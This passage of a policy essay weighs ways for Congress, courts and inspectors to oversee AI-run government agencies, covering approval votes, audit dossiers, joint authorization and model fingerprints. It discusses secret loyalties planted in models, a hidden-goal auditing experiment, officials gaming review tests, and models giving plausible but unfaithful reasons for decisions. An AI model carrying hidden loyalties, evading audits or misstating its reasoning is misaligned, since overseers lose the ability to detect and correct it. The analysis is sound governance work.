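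It is unclear whether Congress could require this, since a president could object that interpreting the law for the executive branch is the president's job. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments against that objection, but they want a stronger case because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power.

Congress would also need to provide a quick way to get a ruling, with a real opponent in the case, such as a group of applicants whose payments the order would delay. Leaving that ruling to one trial judge would be risky because one mistaken interpretation could change every AI copy's decisions at once. *Law-Following AI* suggests giving such disputes to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already sends some election cases to three-judge panels because the rulings in those cases need unusual public acceptance.

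## Can Congress and the courts oversee AI agencies without commanding them?

Congress could leave the president in charge of an agency's AI staff and still decide which AI systems the agency may use. Courts could demand evidence that a system works without telling it how to decide a claim. The AI staff would still take orders from one source, which would avoid many of the conflicting instructions that models handle badly, and people outside the executive branch could block or expose an abuse. The difficulty is mainly timing, because an AI may make a million decisions before an outside check catches a problem.

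### Approving systems as the Senate approves officials

O'Keefe models his proposal on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate votes on department heads and not on clerks, because voting on every clerk would leave little time for anything else. But he argues that if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who leads the department, and that Congress should have a similar say in that design.

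Congress would begin by listing "Protected Use Cases", his term for government functions in which AI could seriously threaten the constitutional order and a remedy after the fact would do little good. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. A statute would then ban AI from those functions unless Congress had specifically authorized it. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly forbids the use of regular troops to enforce domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.

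Two exemptions would apply from the start. Agencies could use narrow AI tools, which are unlikely to replace enough civil servants to be dangerous. They could also develop and test more general systems, since they can't describe a system to Congress in any detail until they have built one. Congress would pay generously for prototypes, partly to attract vendors who might otherwise stay away because they feared Congress would reject the finished product.

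Once a prototype was ready, the president would send Congress a proposal with a technical description, the test results, the safeguards, and a list of who could operate the system and for what purposes. After some bargaining, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill to approve it. The bill could allow security fixes but forbid new uses, or start with a small deployment and let it grow. The approval could also expire after a few years, or lapse if the agency broke a condition. Federal employees who willfully used an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who willfully helped them. A president could pardon the crimes, but a vendor could still face a civil case under the next administration.

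Members of Congress would need help to judge such proposals, so O'Keefe wants a Congressional AI Research Office. The majority and minority parties would each have their own staff there, so that both had experts they trusted, and would share some nonpartisan staff. The office would run its own tests, check other people's, and let members try prototypes in a secure setting. He does not want Congress to depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, because it belongs to the executive branch. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* adds that CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

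The invented benefits agency might be exempt from all of this, because O'Keefe expects Congress to leave out many agencies. Its AI staff could decide claims without any vote, but a linked system that chose which applicants to prosecute for fraud would need one. The order for extra fraud checks in opposition regions is harder to classify, because the checks resemble an investigation but lead to late payments rather than criminal charges. Congress would have to add benefit decisions to the list if it wanted a say over systems that could carry out such an order.

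Congress votes before the AI is deployed, so it doesn't have to act as fast as the AI does. After the vote, the AI staff take orders only from the executive branch, so they don't have a second commander. But Congress would be approving the system, not each order it later receives. An official could misuse an approved system within an hour of the vote, and the only protection would be whatever conditions the bill had set, such as complete logs or limits on who can change the instructions.

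### Who gains when Congress does nothing?

An agency can usually start using AI unless Congress passes legislation to stop it. Medicare's WISeR program, a trial of AI in prior authorization, is a recent example of how hard such use can be to stop. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*, the program began in six states at the start of 2026. Private contractors use AI tools to review requests for certain treatments, and Medicare pays them a share of the spending they prevent.

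Opposition in Congress started well before that. Frankel, DelBene and Pocan (2026), three House members, recalled in a letter that the House Appropriations Committee had unanimously adopted an amendment against the program in September 2025. The amendment didn't become law. In December, four senators asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the program counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn agency rules by a fast-track vote. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) notes that the senators wanted a quick answer because the program was about to start. GAO replied on January 15 and had another 120 days to decide.

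On May 12, more than four months after WISeR began, GAO decided that the program was a rule (reprinted in the Congressional Record, 2026). Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains that this was partly because the program imposed new requirements on doctors and hospitals. On May 20, Democrats introduced a resolution to repeal it (MedCity News, 2026). On July 8, the resolution was still waiting in the Senate and the program was still running (HCC Buddy, *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims*, 2026). Even if both houses had passed the resolution, the president could have vetoed it.

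Under a default ban, the same delays would have kept the AI switched off. This is the best answer to the objection that Congress is too gridlocked for O'Keefe's scheme to work. Gridlock preserves the default, and he would make the default the safer outcome for liberty. The veto would also matter much less, because a president who vetoed an approval bill would only keep the ban in place.

The veto still matters at two points. The statute that creates the ban needs a president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and few presidents will want to sign it. Congress faces the same obstacle, Gorsuch's ratchet, if it later wants to withdraw its approval of a system. Expiry dates on approvals would fix the second problem, since a president who wanted to keep a system would need Congress to approve it again.

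Requiring approval from Congress would reduce agencies' capacity. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a minority could block a useful system just to deny the president a success. Even a cooperative Congress would be slow. If approval takes nine months and the vendor releases a new model every four, two newer models will be out by the time the agency can use the one it proposed. Allowing minor changes in advance would help with security fixes, but probably not with a change of model, which alters behavior the most.

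O'Keefe accepts that these worries are reasonable, but points out that early Congresses fixed the exact number of troops and even their daily rations, and that Congress still takes a close interest in major weapons purchases. These precedents suggest that Congress could manage a dozen important AI systems, but they are not evidence that it could manage the thousands of AI uses in the government's inventory, so the scheme needs a short list of protected functions.

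The exemption for testing also needs tight wording. The Small Business Administration's fraud model was a pilot program, yet it could flag real people's loans. An agency that called every deployment a pilot could avoid asking for approval. A limit on the number of real cases a test may affect would be harder to evade than a definition of "testing".

It is also unclear whether members of Congress want the job. Noveck (2025) told a House hearing that committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at GAO and two other support agencies has shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. More funding could reverse these declines, but it might not change members' incentives. Menashi's *Congressional Incentives and the Admin State* argues that Congress has structural reasons to leave policy to agencies and spend its time on oversight instead of legislation. More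 expert staff may also just move the bureaucracy to Capitol Hill, with unelected people still doing most of the work. O'Keefe himself doubts that his new office would wake Congress "from its current slumber".

### A file, a trigger and a reason to be audited

Caputo would let agencies adopt AI without a vote but require them to document and test it, and he relies on courts more than on Congress to enforce those requirements. His scheme has three parts, all of which would apply directly to a benefits agency.

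The first is a "Model and System Dossier", a file on each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. The benefits agency's file would record whether its AI staff decide claims or only recommend decisions, and how often human reviewers disagree with them. It would describe the training data, give error rates for different groups of applicants, and report what happened when testers tried to make the system fail. It would explain how the agency would detect that a model had gone out of date. Caputo's example is a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which might handle long COVID badly. The file would also log every change to the system and name the officials who can authorize changes.

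The file would become part of the administrative record, the set of documents a court examines when someone challenges an agency's action. A refused applicant could then argue that the agency had tested the model poorly or ignored a known fault. If the vendor claimed some of the information was a trade secret, a judge could let the applicant's experts see it in confidence.

The second part deals with model updates. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, but a model update can change who gets paid without changing the text of the rules. Under the "material-model-change trigger", the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects whenever an update substantially changed the results, the factors behind them, the treatment of particular groups or the system's basic design. If the update in effect rewrote the standard for getting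 benefits, the agency would have to follow the usual process for amending a rule. It would only have to record small updates in the log.

The faulty update that refused honest applicants shows why the trigger needs several tests. Suppose 5 percent of applicants have moved often, and the update cuts their approval rate from 60 to 30 percent. The agency's overall approval rate falls by only 1.5 percentage points (0.05 × 30). If the agency treated a change of 2 points as material, the update would pass a test of the overall rate but badly fail one that compared groups. Running the old and new versions on the same past claims could reveal the problem before any applicant was harmed.

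Caputo writes mainly about retraining and replacing models, but the president's office could order the regional fraud checks by changing a few lines of instructions, without changing the model. To close this gap, Congress would need to make the trigger cover any change to the system that has these effects, including a change to its instructions. The order would then require public notice before it took effect, which would give applicants time to sue.

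The third part, "deference to audit", gives agencies a reason to cooperate. If an agency kept the file, tested and monitored the system, and had independent auditors confirm this, judges would presume the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. An agency that skipped the audit would face more skeptical judges. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed, but not just by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

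This works well for catching mistakes, since the agency has to look for them to earn the presumption. It is riskier when the problem is abuse. An applicant in one of the 12 regions could use the change log to show when the order arrived and who approved it. But if the agency defended the order with a risk score from a well-audited model, a judge might treat the choice of regions as a technical matter and defer. To avoid this, courts would have to apply the presumption only to whether the system works as described, not to whether the instruction is lawful.

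When a court finds a system unlawful, Caputo worries that canceling every decision the system made could overwhelm the agency and leave millions of people waiting, so he often prefers that the court send the matter back to the agency for repair while the decisions stand. This worry is weaker in a fully AI-run agency, because the AI staff could redo a million claims in about two days once someone had fixed the fault. Correction would also reach further than it does now, because a court order to change the AI staff would affect every later decision, whereas overruling one human examiner barely affects the others.

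The trigger could prevent some abuses, while the file mainly exposes them later. Neither gives the AI staff a second source of orders, though a court's ruling would bind the agency as it does today. Lawsuits would be slower than testing, which can run at machine speed.

### Can government become both more capable and easier to understand?

Caputo argues more broadly that AI could end the capability-accountability trap. In his account, more capable agencies became harder to oversee because the resources needed for oversight grew at least as fast as the complexity of the work. He thinks AI may change this because checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it, and because auditors can reuse a good test across many decisions.

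Suppose auditing one version of the benefits model costs $2 million. That is $2 per claim for a million claims, but two cents per claim for 100 million. The cost per claim of human oversight doesn't fall in this way, since reading twice as many files takes twice as many people. The saving shrinks if the agency changes its model often. Auditing a new version every month would cost $24 million a year, regardless of the number of claims.

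AI could also make decisions easier for ordinary people to follow. Applicants often get a form letter that cites a regulation without explaining the decision. Caputo imagines a letter stating that the medical evidence did not rule out desk work, listing the jobs that remain available, and describing what evidence would help on appeal. Committee staff could ask an AI system which assumptions drive an agency's cost estimate and how changing them would affect it.

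He says his claim could fail if the cost of auditing rises in proportion to the complexity of the models, which would make his file one more layer of paperwork. The AI Security Institute's finding that AI systems are getting harder to monitor is a bad sign for his argument. So is the tendency of models to give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. He would counter that tendency by checking each cited fact against the record and testing the stated reason on similar cases. His argument is probably strongest for benefit claims, because the criteria are fairly definite and auditors can estimate error rates from samples and appeals. He would not let AI settle disputes about values, such as how much privacy to give up for security.

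Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, warns that orderly review could help a later leader who wants to abuse the agency. To make AI decisions defensible, a government has to turn vague law into stable tests that an action either passes or fails. Officials can then draft a doubtful action and revise it until it passes. A president's office might learn that the tests flag orders naming regions or postal codes but pass a rule about "incomplete address history" that has nearly the same effect. In a human agency, the office would have had to persuade many people, any of whom might have disclosed the plan.

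In Peterson's model, the danger depends on how many decision points the AI covers, how many drafts officials can try at each, how likely a draft is to pass review and do real harm, and how likely the harm is to last. If each draft has a 2 percent chance of being harmful and passing review, and half of such actions survive long enough to matter, each draft has a 1 percent chance of causing lasting harm. With 20 decision points and ten drafts at each, the chance that at least one of the 200 drafts does so is 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Allowing only two drafts at each point cuts that chance to 33 percent. If officials can still try ten, but courts act fast enough that only 5 percent of harmful actions survive, it falls to 18 percent.

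These figures are invented, and Peterson has no data on how often leaders behave this way. He also concedes that clearer rules might shrink the gray area enough to cancel the danger. But he usefully distinguishes records that outsiders can read, which always reduce the risk in his model, from stable tests that insiders can practice against, which increase it. Reformers tend to introduce the two together. Under Caputo's scheme, the government could publish the change log and the audit results but limit how often the president's office could run draft instructions through the auditors' tests.

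### Faster and narrower checks

Several smaller proposals could work alongside either scheme or without them.

| Proposal | Prevents abuse or exposes it? | Second source of orders? | Works at machine speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reports to Congress | Exposes it, perhaps within minutes | No | The report does, the committee doesn't |
| Automatic compliance with court orders | Stops it once a judge has ruled | Yes, the courts | Only after the ruling |
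| Inspector general for AI | Mostly exposes it | No | Only with AI tools |
| Human sign-off | Prevents it, if the person really checks | Not if the person works for the agency | No |
| Expert agencies under Congress | Prevents it, by closing gaps in the law | No | No |

**Automatic reports.** Besides alerts about abuse, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send designated committees updates in real time or answer congressional subpoenas without waiting for an official's permission. Richardson (2020) describes laws that already require some human-run agencies to report to Congress without White House clearance, and notes that Congress may then hear different views from the agency and the president. For AI staff that would be a minor drawback, since a report informs Congress without giving the AI new orders.

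Committees may struggle to receive or use such reports. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon. They compared six oversight bodies in democracies, including those in Britain, Germany and India, and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give a committee access to secrets often also bar it from learning about particular operations while they are under way. A benefits agency has far fewer secrets, so this obstacle would be smaller there.

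Malik and colleagues also expect hollow compliance, because an agency can easily write a reassuring summary. They would let the committee question the technical reviewers in closed session, where a false story is harder to keep up. They admit they know of no direct test of this idea and that legislators tend to avoid such laborious oversight. The 72 hours would be much too long for a benefits agency, which could decide more than 1.4 million claims in that time.

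An automatic report could go to the committee as soon as an instruction changed. It should probably cover only instructions, not individual decisions, because if the AI staff flagged even one in 1,000 of a million daily decisions, the committee would receive 1,000 reports a day. The officials being reported on must also have no control over the software that sends the reports, because they could order it to stop reporting before they gave any other improper instruction.

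**Court orders.** An agency whose AI staff complied automatically could halt unlawful fraud checks within minutes of a ruling, with no official to stall. This would add a second source of orders, but a limited one, since courts can already command agencies and the AI would only need to rank a valid court order above the president's. In practice, the system would need a secure way to confirm that an order was real and to learn whether a higher court had suspended it. A person would still need to turn an order to treat applicants "fairly" into instructions. Automatic compliance also wouldn't shorten the week it might take to get the ruling, so O'Keefe and colleagues ask how court injunctions can remain useful against a government that acts this fast.

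**An inspector general for AI.** An agency has to be audited to earn deference. Caputo suggests that the agency's own auditors, GAO, the inspectors general, and a central reviewer share the work. The central reviewer might sit in the Office of Management and Budget, but that office reports to the president and would be a poor judge of the president's own orders.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* makes the same objection to nearly all existing testing. It argues that executive agencies have good reason to look for a model's hidden loyalty to its developer or a foreign power, but no reason to look for loyalty to themselves. The agencies also control the companies' government contracts and export licenses and can bring antitrust cases against them, so the companies may learn to anticipate what the evaluator would like. The paper recommends that Congress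 put an evaluator in GAO or in a similarly protected new body.

Such an evaluator would need much deeper access than most outside testers get. The Foundation for American Innovation cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams succeeded only when they could examine the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data. The team that could only question the model failed. An inspector general who could only submit test applications would probably miss a secret loyalty too.

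Existing inspectors general sit inside the executive branch, which leaves them exposed to dismissal. Good Morning America reports that lawsuits over the administration's dismissal of several inspectors general are still in the courts, and that a Senate bill would explicitly declare the dismissals illegal. One of the newly appointed inspectors general oversees the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the government's high-impact AI uses. Brewminate carries a proposal for an AI oversight authority for national security systems, modeled on the board that reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. After *Slaughter*, such a body would be safer under Congress if its work were limited to inspecting and reporting.

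**Human sign-off.** Requiring an official to approve each decision may not prevent abuse, because officials could have too little time to review them. If 40 officials had to sign a million benefit decisions in a seven-hour day, each would have about one second per claim. Giving every claim five minutes would take about 12,000 officials, and the agency would no longer be AI-run in any useful sense.

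Even with enough time, people tend to accept what software recommends. Caputo would detect this by measuring how quickly each official approves decisions and how often they overrule the AI, and he would require written reasons in the most serious cases. An official who never disagrees probably isn't checking. According to HCC Buddy, Medicare says that a licensed clinician, not the technology, recommends refusing payment under WISeR. Those two measurements would show how reliable that assurance is, which is especially important because the contractors earn more when Medicare pays for less.

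Sign-off makes more sense for rare decisions with large effects. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests it for very large shifts in how an AI company allocates its safety-testing effort, while AI handles the routine choices. In a benefits agency, the equivalent would be a change to the instructions that every copy of the AI follows. A few people could read each change properly, but they could prevent an abuse only if they were free to refuse approval.

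**Expert agencies under Congress.** In *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*, Bhagwat and Brownstein (2025) proposed that Congress create advisory agencies to recover some of the expertise it would lose when presidents took control of independent commissions. The agencies would have expert staff and members from both parties, and would draft bills on technical subjects. Because they couldn't make rules or decide cases, Congress could keep them free of presidential control, as it does its own committee staff. Each bill would need the support of a bipartisan supermajority of the agency's members. Both houses would then have to hold a prompt yes-or-no vote, with no filibuster in the Senate. The president could still veto a bill that passed.

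An agency like this could write detailed rules that leave AI staff less room for abuse, but it could do little once abuse had begun.

The guaranteed vote could also ease gridlock in O'Keefe's scheme, since congressional leaders could no longer kill a proposed AI system by ignoring it. But without the filibuster, a president whose party held both houses could win approval for an obedient system on a party-line vote. Requiring a bipartisan group of experts to endorse each system first, as Bhagwat and Brownstein propose for bills, would restore some protection, but it would also let either party's experts block the system.

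## Can control of the AI systems be divided without bringing drift back?

Control of an AI-run agency includes at least four powers: giving the AI staff orders, changing the model they run on, stopping their actions in advance, and seeing what they have done. Under unified control, one office has all four. But most conflicting instructions can be avoided if only the orders come from one office. Other bodies could hold the remaining powers, provided they can't block the correction of mistakes.

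### Four powers and who could hold them

| Power | Example in the benefits agency | Possible holder | How the holder could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving orders | Telling every copy to run extra fraud checks | The president, through the agency head | Aiming the checks at opponents |
| Changing the model | Installing the developer's next version | A technical office, with a second body's consent | Training in a policy that nobody announced |
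| Stopping an action | Suspending the checks | A court, or an automatic pause written into the statute | Blocking lawful policies |
| Seeing what happened | Reading the logs and testing the model | Inspectors who work for Congress | Leaking applicants' records |

Under American law, the power to stop an action is the hardest to assign. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't give it to officials whom the president can't fire, and neither house acting alone can overturn an agency's decision. The remaining options are to give the power to the courts or write it into the statute itself, which might suspend any instruction that names a region until a judge has reviewed it.

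The powers also overlap. Someone who can retrain the model may not need to give orders, because they could train it to treat certain regions as suspicious, and it would then run the extra checks anyway. A body that can stop orders could block everything until the president issued the instructions it wanted, which would make it a second commander. Congress could limit this by letting the body stop an order only for a stated legal reason.

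On the line from 0 to 10, an agency that had drifted from the statute's 5 to 7 could stay there because the president and Congress had to agree on any correction. Now suppose either side can restore the last approved version of the model and its instructions, which put policy at 5, but neither can move policy anywhere else alone. The president, who wants 0, would restore 5. If the agency had drifted to 3 instead, Congress would want to restore 5 but would have to go through a court.

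Statutes allow a range of policies, so the president should stay free to choose within that range. The rule also helps only if an earlier version of the model worked. It would quickly undo the faulty update that refused honest applicants, but if every version had mishandled long COVID, there would be no good version to restore.

New instructions could also wait 24 hours before taking effect, which would give a court or an inspector time to notice a harmful one. A return to an earlier version would take effect at once, so the delay wouldn't prolong a fault introduced since that version.

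### When do separate powers stop officials from helping themselves?

Economists have asked a similar question about whole governments. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) assume that politicians may abuse power for their own benefit and that elections only partly restrain them. They find that dividing power between an executive and a legislature helps if the two have conflicting interests and must both agree on policy.

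Forteza and Pereyra (2017) use a simple version of this idea in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*. The executive decides how much public money politicians can take for themselves in total, and the legislature then decides who gets it. Because the legislature would keep all of it, the executive sets the total at zero, even if neither body is honest.

A benefits agency could separate the size of a decision from its target in the same way. The president's office could decide how many extra fraud checks to run, while a random draw or a published formula determined which claims to check. An office that wanted to punish opposition regions would gain little from ordering more checks, because many would fall on its own supporters. But the agency couldn't quickly send investigators to a region with a real fraud problem unless the formula reflected the evidence.

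Separation can also make abuse worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), describes a "common pool" problem, which arises when several bodies can draw on the same resource and none bears all of the resulting harm. Suppose three offices can each order the AI staff to hold up claims. Every thousand holds are worth 2 to the office that orders them, but they cause public anger that does 3 in harm, split equally among the three offices. Each office gains 2 and loses only 1 from its own holds, so it goes ahead. When all three do so, each gains 2 and loses 3. A single office would lose the full 3 for every 2 it gained, so it would leave the claims alone.

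The effects of dividing power depend on whether the division splits one decision into parts or gives several offices the same power. If three offices could each give the AI staff orders, there would be more conflicting instructions and more abuse.

The theory is mainly about officials who enrich themselves, but people may abuse an AI-run agency for other reasons. If the president wants to punish opponents and the other body doesn't care, the two lack the conflict of interest that the arrangement relies on.

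### Could voters elect a separate head for each field?

In *The Unbundled Executive*, Berry and Gersen (2008) propose dividing executive power by subject. Voters might directly elect an education executive, an agriculture executive and a war executive, each with sole charge of their own field.

They assume that in every field, most voters want one policy and an interest group wants another. The group offers the executive a campaign contribution or a bribe, and the executive would like to accept without losing the next election. Suppose there are three fields and voters reelect anyone who satisfies them in two. A single executive can sell the policy in the third and stay in office. If each field has its own executive, none can make up for selling a policy by pleasing voters in another field.

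This partly answers Hamilton's objection about blame, because voters know who is responsible for a failure in a field if one executive has exclusive authority over it. Each agency's AI staff would also still have one commander.

American states already divide control in a similar way. In 2002 the average state had 6.7 elected executive offices, and 43 states elected their attorney general. Berry and Gersen report from their own statistical work that some division of this kind moves policy closer to what the public wants, but that too much moves it further away. Voters can't keep track of dozens of officials, and policies that depend on each other may clash. For example, a benefits agency that needs tax records to check claims would have to negotiate with a separately elected head of the tax agency.

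Exclusive authority also leaves abuse within an official's own field unchecked. An elected head of benefits could order extra checks in regions that had voted for a rival, but couldn't combine them with tax audits and prosecutions, as Gorsuch feared a president might.

Berry and Gersen put the chance of such a reform in the federal government at about zero. After *Slaughter*, it would almost certainly need a constitutional amendment. Calabresi and Terrell (2009) reject the idea in their reply, *The Fatally Flawed Theory of the Unbundled Executive*.

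Appointing the specialists would be easier, but Berry and Gersen think it would remove much of the benefit, because a president who chose a bad benefits chief could still win reelection on other issues. Some experimental evidence also favors elections. In Azfar and Nelson's *Transparency, wages, and the separation of powers* (2007), participants played officials who could hide corrupt gains, and elected law enforcers worked harder to expose corruption than appointed ones. An elected inspector of government AI might be similarly diligent, at least about faults that voters could understand.

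### Why might voters remove the checks?

Any division of control needs lasting political support, and voters have sometimes chosen to abolish checks on their leaders. In Venezuela in 1999, 72 percent of those voting approved a constitution that moved legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez. More than 60 percent of those voting also chose to strengthen the president in Ecuador in 2008 and in Bolivia in 2009.

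Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, explain this by modeling a society with a poor majority and a rich minority. Politicians care about their own income group and about money for themselves. The majority first votes on whether to have checks, then elects a president and a legislature. After the election, the rich may manage to organize and offer politicians bribes to redistribute less.

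Without checks, the president takes some public money and gives the rest to the poor. He already has the policy and the money he wants, so the rich can't offer enough to change his mind. With checks, he can't take public money, so a bribe becomes much more attractive and the rich can buy his support for less.

Suppose tax revenue is 100 and a president without checks would keep 10. If a bribed president would give the poor nothing, poor voters do better without checks if the chance of bribery is above 10 percent. When politicians care more about their own group, even a bribed president gives the poor something, so the threshold changes.

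Acemoglu and colleagues apply this to countries with weak institutions, where the rich have great influence outside elections. In an AI-run agency, the comparable danger would be that a vendor offers a lucrative job to a poorly paid reviewer who can approve or block its model. A president who already controls the agency would probably cost far more to influence.

Forteza and Pereyra offer a different explanation based on gridlock, which also covers presidents whose programs the rich supported, such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Carlos Menem in Argentina. They assume that the legislature always blocks reform and that voters aren't sure whether reform is necessary. Voters will give the president special powers if they expect to gain more from reform than they lose from the corruption those powers allow. A president who wants the powers badly enough may claim that reform is necessary whether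 or not it is, so voters will disregard the claim. They may still grant the powers if they already thought reform was probably necessary.

A reviewer who often delayed benefit payments would give a president a good argument for abolishing the review. Checks on government AI may therefore last longer if they rarely interfere with things voters want.

Optional approval is one way to interfere less. Nzelibe and Stephenson (2010), in *Complementary Constraints*, consider a president deciding whether to start a military intervention. The voter gains 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it fails and 0.5 if the president stays out, so the voter wants intervention only when success is more likely than failure. But there is a 25 percent chance that an interest group has captured the president, who then favors intervention more than the voter does.

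The voter's best strategy is to reelect the president after a success, never after a failure, and 60 percent of the time if the president stayed out. An honest president then intervenes only if the chance of success is above 55 percent, and a captured one if it is above 35 percent. The honest president is too cautious because the voter has to punish failure harshly in case the president is captured. If Congress must also approve interventions, it will stop some bad ones, so the voter can be more forgiving. An honest president then intervenes more readily, which may partly or fully make up for the policies Congress blocks.

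Nzelibe and Stephenson conclude that voters do better still if the president may ask for approval but doesn't have to. Voters can then judge a president who acted alone more severely than one who asked. For an AI-run agency, the president could choose to submit a new instruction for outside review, and the agency would have to publish whether it passed.

This depends on voters noticing, and Nzelibe and Stephenson limit their claim to prominent issues and two or three decision-makers. Few people would know whether an instruction about incomplete addresses had passed review. The threat of losing votes also would not restrain a president who intends to interfere with the election.

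Sharing power need not blur responsibility. *Folk Theories and Constitutional Values* finds that in American states from 1970 to 2010, the legislative veto, which lets legislators cancel an agency's action, was associated with stronger executive accountability for what agencies did. This is a correlation, and the states that kept the veto may have differed in other ways.

### Keys, fingerprints and shared access

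Forethought's proposals against AI-assisted seizures of power mostly divide the power to change a model and the power to see how people use it. They begin with rules against AI that serves one person. Under these rules, government AI should follow the law and not serve partisan interests, and no individual should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Models that help build other models should refuse to insert secret loyalties. Developers would include such rules in their model specifications, and governments would include them in their contracts.

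Forethought warns that a very cautious rule could make the AI much less useful, making it easier for a leader to remove the rule. A model may also fail to detect abuse within one conversation, because an early step can look like ordinary politics. Reviewers would so read the logs of many conversations alongside information about each user's job. In the benefits agency, they might find that ten harmless-looking instructions had together delayed payments in the same 12 regions.

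The next safeguard is joint authorization. Several people would have to approve access to versions of a model without its usual restrictions, and more than one person would review the code used to build the model. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work.

Requiring two people to agree can slow down repairs, but adding a third can solve this if any two of the three can approve a change. Suppose each person with authority to change the model has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to an improper change and a 90 percent chance of being available in an emergency, and that all these chances are independent.

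| Who must approve a change | Chance that an improper change passes | Chance that enough people are available |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two people | 1% | 81% |
| Any two of three people | 2.8% | 97.2% |

If any two of three people can control the AI systems by agreeing, the agency is safer from abuse and quicker to repair than with one person in charge. This depends on the three deciding independently, so they shouldn't all owe their jobs to the same official.

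Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model right after training. This is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. If the court, the inspectors and the agency each keep a copy of the fingerprint, any of them can check that the agency is still running the approved model. The check can't reveal a secret loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was taken. It also wouldn't detect a change to the written instructions, so the agency should fingerprint those too.

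Finally, several bodies would share access to the most capable AI. Forethought wants dangerous capabilities to go to trusted outsiders, such as auditors and representatives of both branches of government, with several groups monitoring their use. It would also give legislators from all major parties information about the systems. Opposition committee staff could then test each update to the benefits model themselves. They would be using the power to see and would not give the AI staff orders.

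Contracts could also give both the government and the developer a veto over especially dangerous uses. But a government may exclude a company that insists on such limits, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that one side acting alone can't remove technically enforced contract terms or outside oversight, and that a leader may consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity appears. This argument is more convincing when another body operates the safeguard than when the president's own office does. A fingerprint held by a court still works after the president has dismissed every technician in the agency, as long as the court can read the model the agency is running.

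### A different model for each agency

Governments could also buy AI from several companies. Forethought recommends this for the military and other critical systems, because relying on one supplier creates a single point of failure. If several developers have similarly capable models, those models can monitor each other.

Using a different AI model in each agency makes it more likely that at least one agency's model has a secret loyalty, but much less likely that all of them do. Suppose five agencies need AI staff and every model on the market has an independent 2 percent chance of containing a secret loyalty. If all five agencies use the same model, there is a 2 percent chance that somebody secretly controls all of them. If each agency uses a different model, the chance that at least one has a secret loyalty rises to about 10 percent (1 − 0.98⁵), but it becomes extremely unlikely that all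 five do.

That is probably a good trade-off if the other four agencies can help repair the fifth. It is worse if one compromised agency could do irreparable damage alone, as the army might. Auditors would also have to test five models, at five times the cost if they can't reuse work from one model on the others.

Using different models helps less against a president who openly gives abusive orders, because the same person directs every agency. Five models might respond differently to the same order, so at least one is more likely to refuse a plan that needs all five agencies. But the White House could choose the most compliant model for each agency, so someone else should check those choices.

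Splitting an agency's claims among several models would be a mistake, because two applicants with identical records might get different answers. A second model would be more useful for checking the first one's decisions.

### When is a veto worth what it costs?

Vetoes have drawbacks even when nobody attempts an abuse. Bandiera, Best and colleagues measured this in an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan (*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*). In some offices, they shifted authority over purchases from the monitors to the officers who did the buying. Prices fell by 9 percent with no loss of quality, so the monitors' power had cost more there than it saved. Prices fell further where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year.

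Suppose, using invented numbers, that an abuse of an AI-run agency during a president's term would do 100 units of harm, and that a veto would stop 80 percent of attempts. The veto would also cause 4 units of harm per term through uncorrected drift and delayed policies, whether or not anyone attempts an abuse. Since it would prevent an average of 80 units of harm per attempt, it would do more good than harm if the chance of an attempt during the term is above 5 percent (4 ÷ 80).

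The 80 percent might come from three people, any of whom can stop an order. If each has an independent 42 percent chance of objecting to an abuse, the chance that at least one objects is about 80 percent (1 − 0.58³). But if the president appoints all three from the same circle of advisers and they always decide alike, only 42 percent of abuses meet an objection, and the break-even chance rises to 9.5 percent. If the president also picks them for loyalty and they object to only 10 percent of abuses, it rises to 40 percent.

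Robinson and Torvik (2008), in *Endogenous Presidentialism*, describe the same weakness in whole governments. They assume that presidents have more power over their own coalition than prime ministers do, and show that a presidential system can then have formally separate powers without more checks than a parliamentary one. The power to fire veto holders has much the same effect as the power to appoint them, because the others may start to decide alike once the president dismisses one.

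The answer also depends on whether anyone can repair the harm. If the abuse delays benefit payments and a court later repairs three quarters of the damage, only 25 units remain. The veto then prevents 20 units of harm per attempt and is worthwhile only if the chance of abuse is at least 20 percent. But if a president used AI staff to rig an election, later governments might never be able to undo it. If that harm came to 1,000 units, the same veto would be worthwhile at a 0.5 percent chance of abuse.

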